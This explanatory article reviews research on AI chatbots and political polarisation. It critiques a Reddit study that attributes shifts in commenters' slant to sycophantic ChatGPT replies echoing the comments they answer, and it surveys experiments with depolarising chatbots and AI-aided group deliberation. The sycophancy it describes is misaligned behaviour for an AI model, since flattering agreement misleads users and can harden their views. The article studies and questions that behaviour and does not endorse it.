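
Reddit doesn't record who used ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues looked for signs of its use in the comments. They checked whether comments became longer, contained more passive verbs or were easier for an older language model, GPT-2, to predict. They also ran every comment through an OpenAI detector that estimates the probability that a person wrote a given text. They labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest probabilities as AI-assisted.

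Replies with this label tended to move away from their author's usual slant and towards the slant of the comment they answered. This echoing reinforces the shared view when both people are on the same side and brings opponents closer together, though the effect between opponents was weaker. Wang and colleagues see the pattern as a form of sycophancy and use it to explain how opinions could move apart without more hostility, since a polite reply that agrees with an ally strengthens the ally's view.

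Most of the change in slant came from less active authors, those outside the top tenth by number of comments. Their slant shifted about four times as far as that of the most active authors, and they showed more signs of AI use. But hostility fell more among the most active authors. It also fell in comments the detector attributed to people, and the researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments had changed the tone of the whole forum.

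### Why the finding on slant is doubtful

The study's own figures suggest that slant hardly changed when ChatGPT appeared. The table splits the main result into the change in each of the two years. Negative numbers mean a move in the liberal direction.

| Authors | Change in 2021–22 | Change in 2022–23 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal, most active | +0.0021 | −0.0001 | −0.0022 |
| Liberal, less active | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
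| Conservative, most active | −0.0022 | −0.0003 | +0.0019 |
| Conservative, less active | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the year before ChatGPT, when both sides moved towards the middle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the previous year's pattern, not an absolute divergence. But that pattern probably results from how they classified the authors.

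The researchers would class someone as liberal if they posted two comments in October 2021 and used the phrase "gun violence" in one of them. That person's comments from that autumn look liberal because the phrase is what got them classed as liberal. Their next few comments will probably contain no phrase on the list and score 0, which looks like a move to the centre. This regression to the mean affects the comparison year, whose first three months overlap with the period used for classing authors, but hardly affects the ChatGPT year, which began nine months after that period ended. Subtracting one year from the other then produces apparent polarisation even if nobody has changed.

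If this explanation is right, the effect should be largest among people who comment rarely, because a single phrase matters most for them, and they do show the biggest apparent shift. The researchers' own checks point the same way. When they pretended that ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, liberal users seemed to move 0.0033 in the conservative direction and conservative users 0.0030 in the liberal direction. Wang and colleagues conclude that Reddit wasn't already polarising, but a false release date should produce an effect near zero, and this one produced an effect as large as the main result in the opposite direction.

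The signs of AI use have a similar problem. The detector rated less active authors' comments as slightly more human after ChatGPT's release than before it. The comments looked more AI-written only when compared with the previous year.

The detector seems unreliable. It gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human, although three of the four three-month periods came before ChatGPT existed. When one author said that ChatGPT had written most of their comment, the detector gave it a 13% chance of being human. Half of all comments scored below 16.5% and a quarter below 1%, so this comment probably missed the cut-off for the AI-assisted group. Wang and colleagues argue that errors average out over millions of comments, but this is true only of random errors, and not if the detector tends to mistake long, formal comments for AI. A long reply to a post about gun violence has more room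 to mention gun violence, so it is more likely to look like an echo whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Even real AI use could change the score without changing the opinion expressed. If somebody asks ChatGPT to polish a comment and it replaces "Obamacare" with "Affordable Care Act", the score moves in the liberal direction, even if the comment calls for abolishing the law. The researchers compared their score with seven other programs that classify political text, and each explained less than 0.1% of the score's variation.

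The finding that hostility fell is firmer, because the fall occurred in the ChatGPT year. However, the midterm elections were on 8 November 2022, three weeks before the release, so the months before the release, unlike the months after it, included the end of an election campaign. The comparison year had no midterms. Wang and colleagues checked whether the election could explain the change in slant, but report no such check for hostility. If the forum became calmer after the election, that would also explain why hostility fell in comments attributed to people, and why it fell most among commenters with few signs of AI use.

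The data end in March 2023, when few people had been using ChatGPT for long, so early users may not resemble later ones. A polite comment also doesn't show how its writer feels about the other party.

### Chatbots designed to reduce polarisation

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers know who talked to a chatbot and can ask those people what they think. In DeliberationBench, ordinary chats left the gap between Democrats and Republicans unchanged. Other researchers have therefore tested chatbots instructed to bring people closer together.

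A chatbot can make someone's position less extreme just by arguing against it, but its manner affects how they feel about people who disagree with them. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants gave their views on the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme view. In one version it was blunt, and in another it acknowledged their points, asked questions and avoided flatly contradicting them. A control group chatted about firefighters.

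Both versions made people's positions less extreme than the control group's, by about the same amount (d = 0.27 for the listening version and 0.28 for the blunt one). Only the listening version also made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them (d = 0.23 on a scale from cold to warm and 0.31 on ratings of traits such as meanness and intelligence). It also left people more willing to talk to a human opponent than the blunt version did. People who talked to the blunt version gave lower ratings on the scale from cold to warm than people who chatted about firefighters.

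Hruschka and Appel measured everything straight after the chat, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted.

Feelings can also improve while positions stay the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak for the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might hear from a chatbot speaking as a Republican who also opposed them.

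The study measured affective polarisation as warmth towards one's own party minus warmth towards the other, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap averaged 47.5 points beforehand. People whose chatbot spoke for the other party and agreed with their views ended with a gap 5.3 points smaller than people whose chatbot spoke for their own party and agreed with their views, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other party. They also saw the two parties as 9.6 points closer together on the issue. A chatbot that spoke for people's own party but disagreed with their views reduced the gap in warmth by 3.1 points. This counts as less polarisation under this measure, but it happened mostly because people felt cooler towards their own party, not because they felt much warmer towards the other.

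Participants' own positions did not become more or less extreme. The comparison group had talked to an agreeing ally, which could have made them more partisan and so explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues equate a two-point drop in the gap with reversing about three years of growing hostility between the American parties, but the differences in warmth had vanished a month or more later. People who had talked to a disagreeing ally still thought their own party was further from their view, which was the only effect that lasted.

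*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found nearly the opposite pattern. In the first experiment, 811 Americans who were for or against changing the level of US support for Ukraine talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes. One version tried to persuade them that the current level was right, and the other validated whatever they thought. Most people did not change their answer. But on a seven-point scale, the gap between liberals and conservatives fell from 1.86 to 1.58 among those who talked to the persuading chatbot, while it barely moved in the other group, from 1.80 to 1.84. The effect on how extreme people's positions were lasted at least a month. The persuading chatbot also increased how well people said they understood their opponents, but not how much they liked them.

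Walter's second experiment, on immigration, suggests that a conversation may not be necessary to make views less extreme. Some participants talked to the chatbot, some talked to a person who could earn a dollar for persuading them, and some just read the persuaders' list of arguments. Average distance from the middle of the scale fell by 0.14 points after the AI chat, 0.10 after the human chat and 0.24 after the text. Walter's summary describes all three reductions as significant, but the one after the human chat was not. The experiment had no untreated group, so some of each drop may also come from people answering less extremely the second time. Only the AI chat significantly improved how people felt about opponents, and only the AI chat significantly raised agreement that opponents share one's moral values (by 2.9 points out of 100).

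The table shows how separately positions and feelings moved in these experiments.

| What the chatbot did | Own position | Feelings about people | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued bluntly (Hruschka and Appel) | Less extreme | No warmer towards opponents | Not measured |
| Argued while listening (Hruschka and Appel) | Less extreme | Warmer towards opponents | Not measured |
| Spoke as an agreeing opponent (Kim and colleagues) | No clear change | Warmer towards the other party | Effect gone |
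| Spoke as a disagreeing ally (Kim and colleagues) | No clear change | Cooler towards own party | Effect on feelings gone |
| Argued for the middle, first experiment (Walter) | Less extreme | More understanding, no more liking | Effect on position remained |

People may not choose to use such chatbots. Kim and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with the chatbot that matched both their party and their view. Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the persuading version less than the validating one. These findings support Brady and Finkel's point that a company competing for attention has little reason to offer a chatbot that argues with its users.

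Moving people toward the middle is not always an improvement. Walter calls his definition of the middle debatable, because he set it as keeping support for Ukraine at its current level, which a new government could change in a day. Hruschka and Appel limit their aim to disagreements within democratic bounds, because a chatbot that softened everyone's views could also make people more tolerant of racist views.

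### AI in group discussions

Conversations between one person and a chatbot are poor evidence of what happens in a meeting or a group chat, where people also respond to one another. The best-known experiment on groups is *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), in which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups of British people write down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, members ranked and criticised them, and the model revised the top-ranked one. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

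The members did not talk to one another directly, so the experiment tested a way of writing a joint statement more than it tested discussion. The model also had an instruction to look for agreement, unlike an assistant that helps one member write a more forceful message.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for live conversations and gave some of them AI suggestions for rephrasing their messages more politely. Conversations improved and people became more willing to respect the other side's right to its views, but their positions on gun control did not change. Kim and colleagues found something similar with chatbots. In the more recent experiment by Huq and colleagues, in which people could move between live groups, AI suggestions also improved relations more than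 they changed opinions.

There is little direct evidence on how language models affect group polarisation, in which like-minded people make one another more extreme. Tessler's groups were looking for common ground, Argyle's pairs disagreed from the start, and Huq's participants could leave at any time. The experiments on sycophancy show the effects of a chatbot that agrees with the user, but only with one person at a time.

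Researchers could test group polarisation directly by bringing together groups of six people who all mildly oppose a bus strike, then letting some groups discuss it alone and others with a chatbot. The chatbot might harden a group's view by agreeing with whoever spoke last. It might also moderate that view by being the only participant to mention the drivers' eleven-hour shifts.
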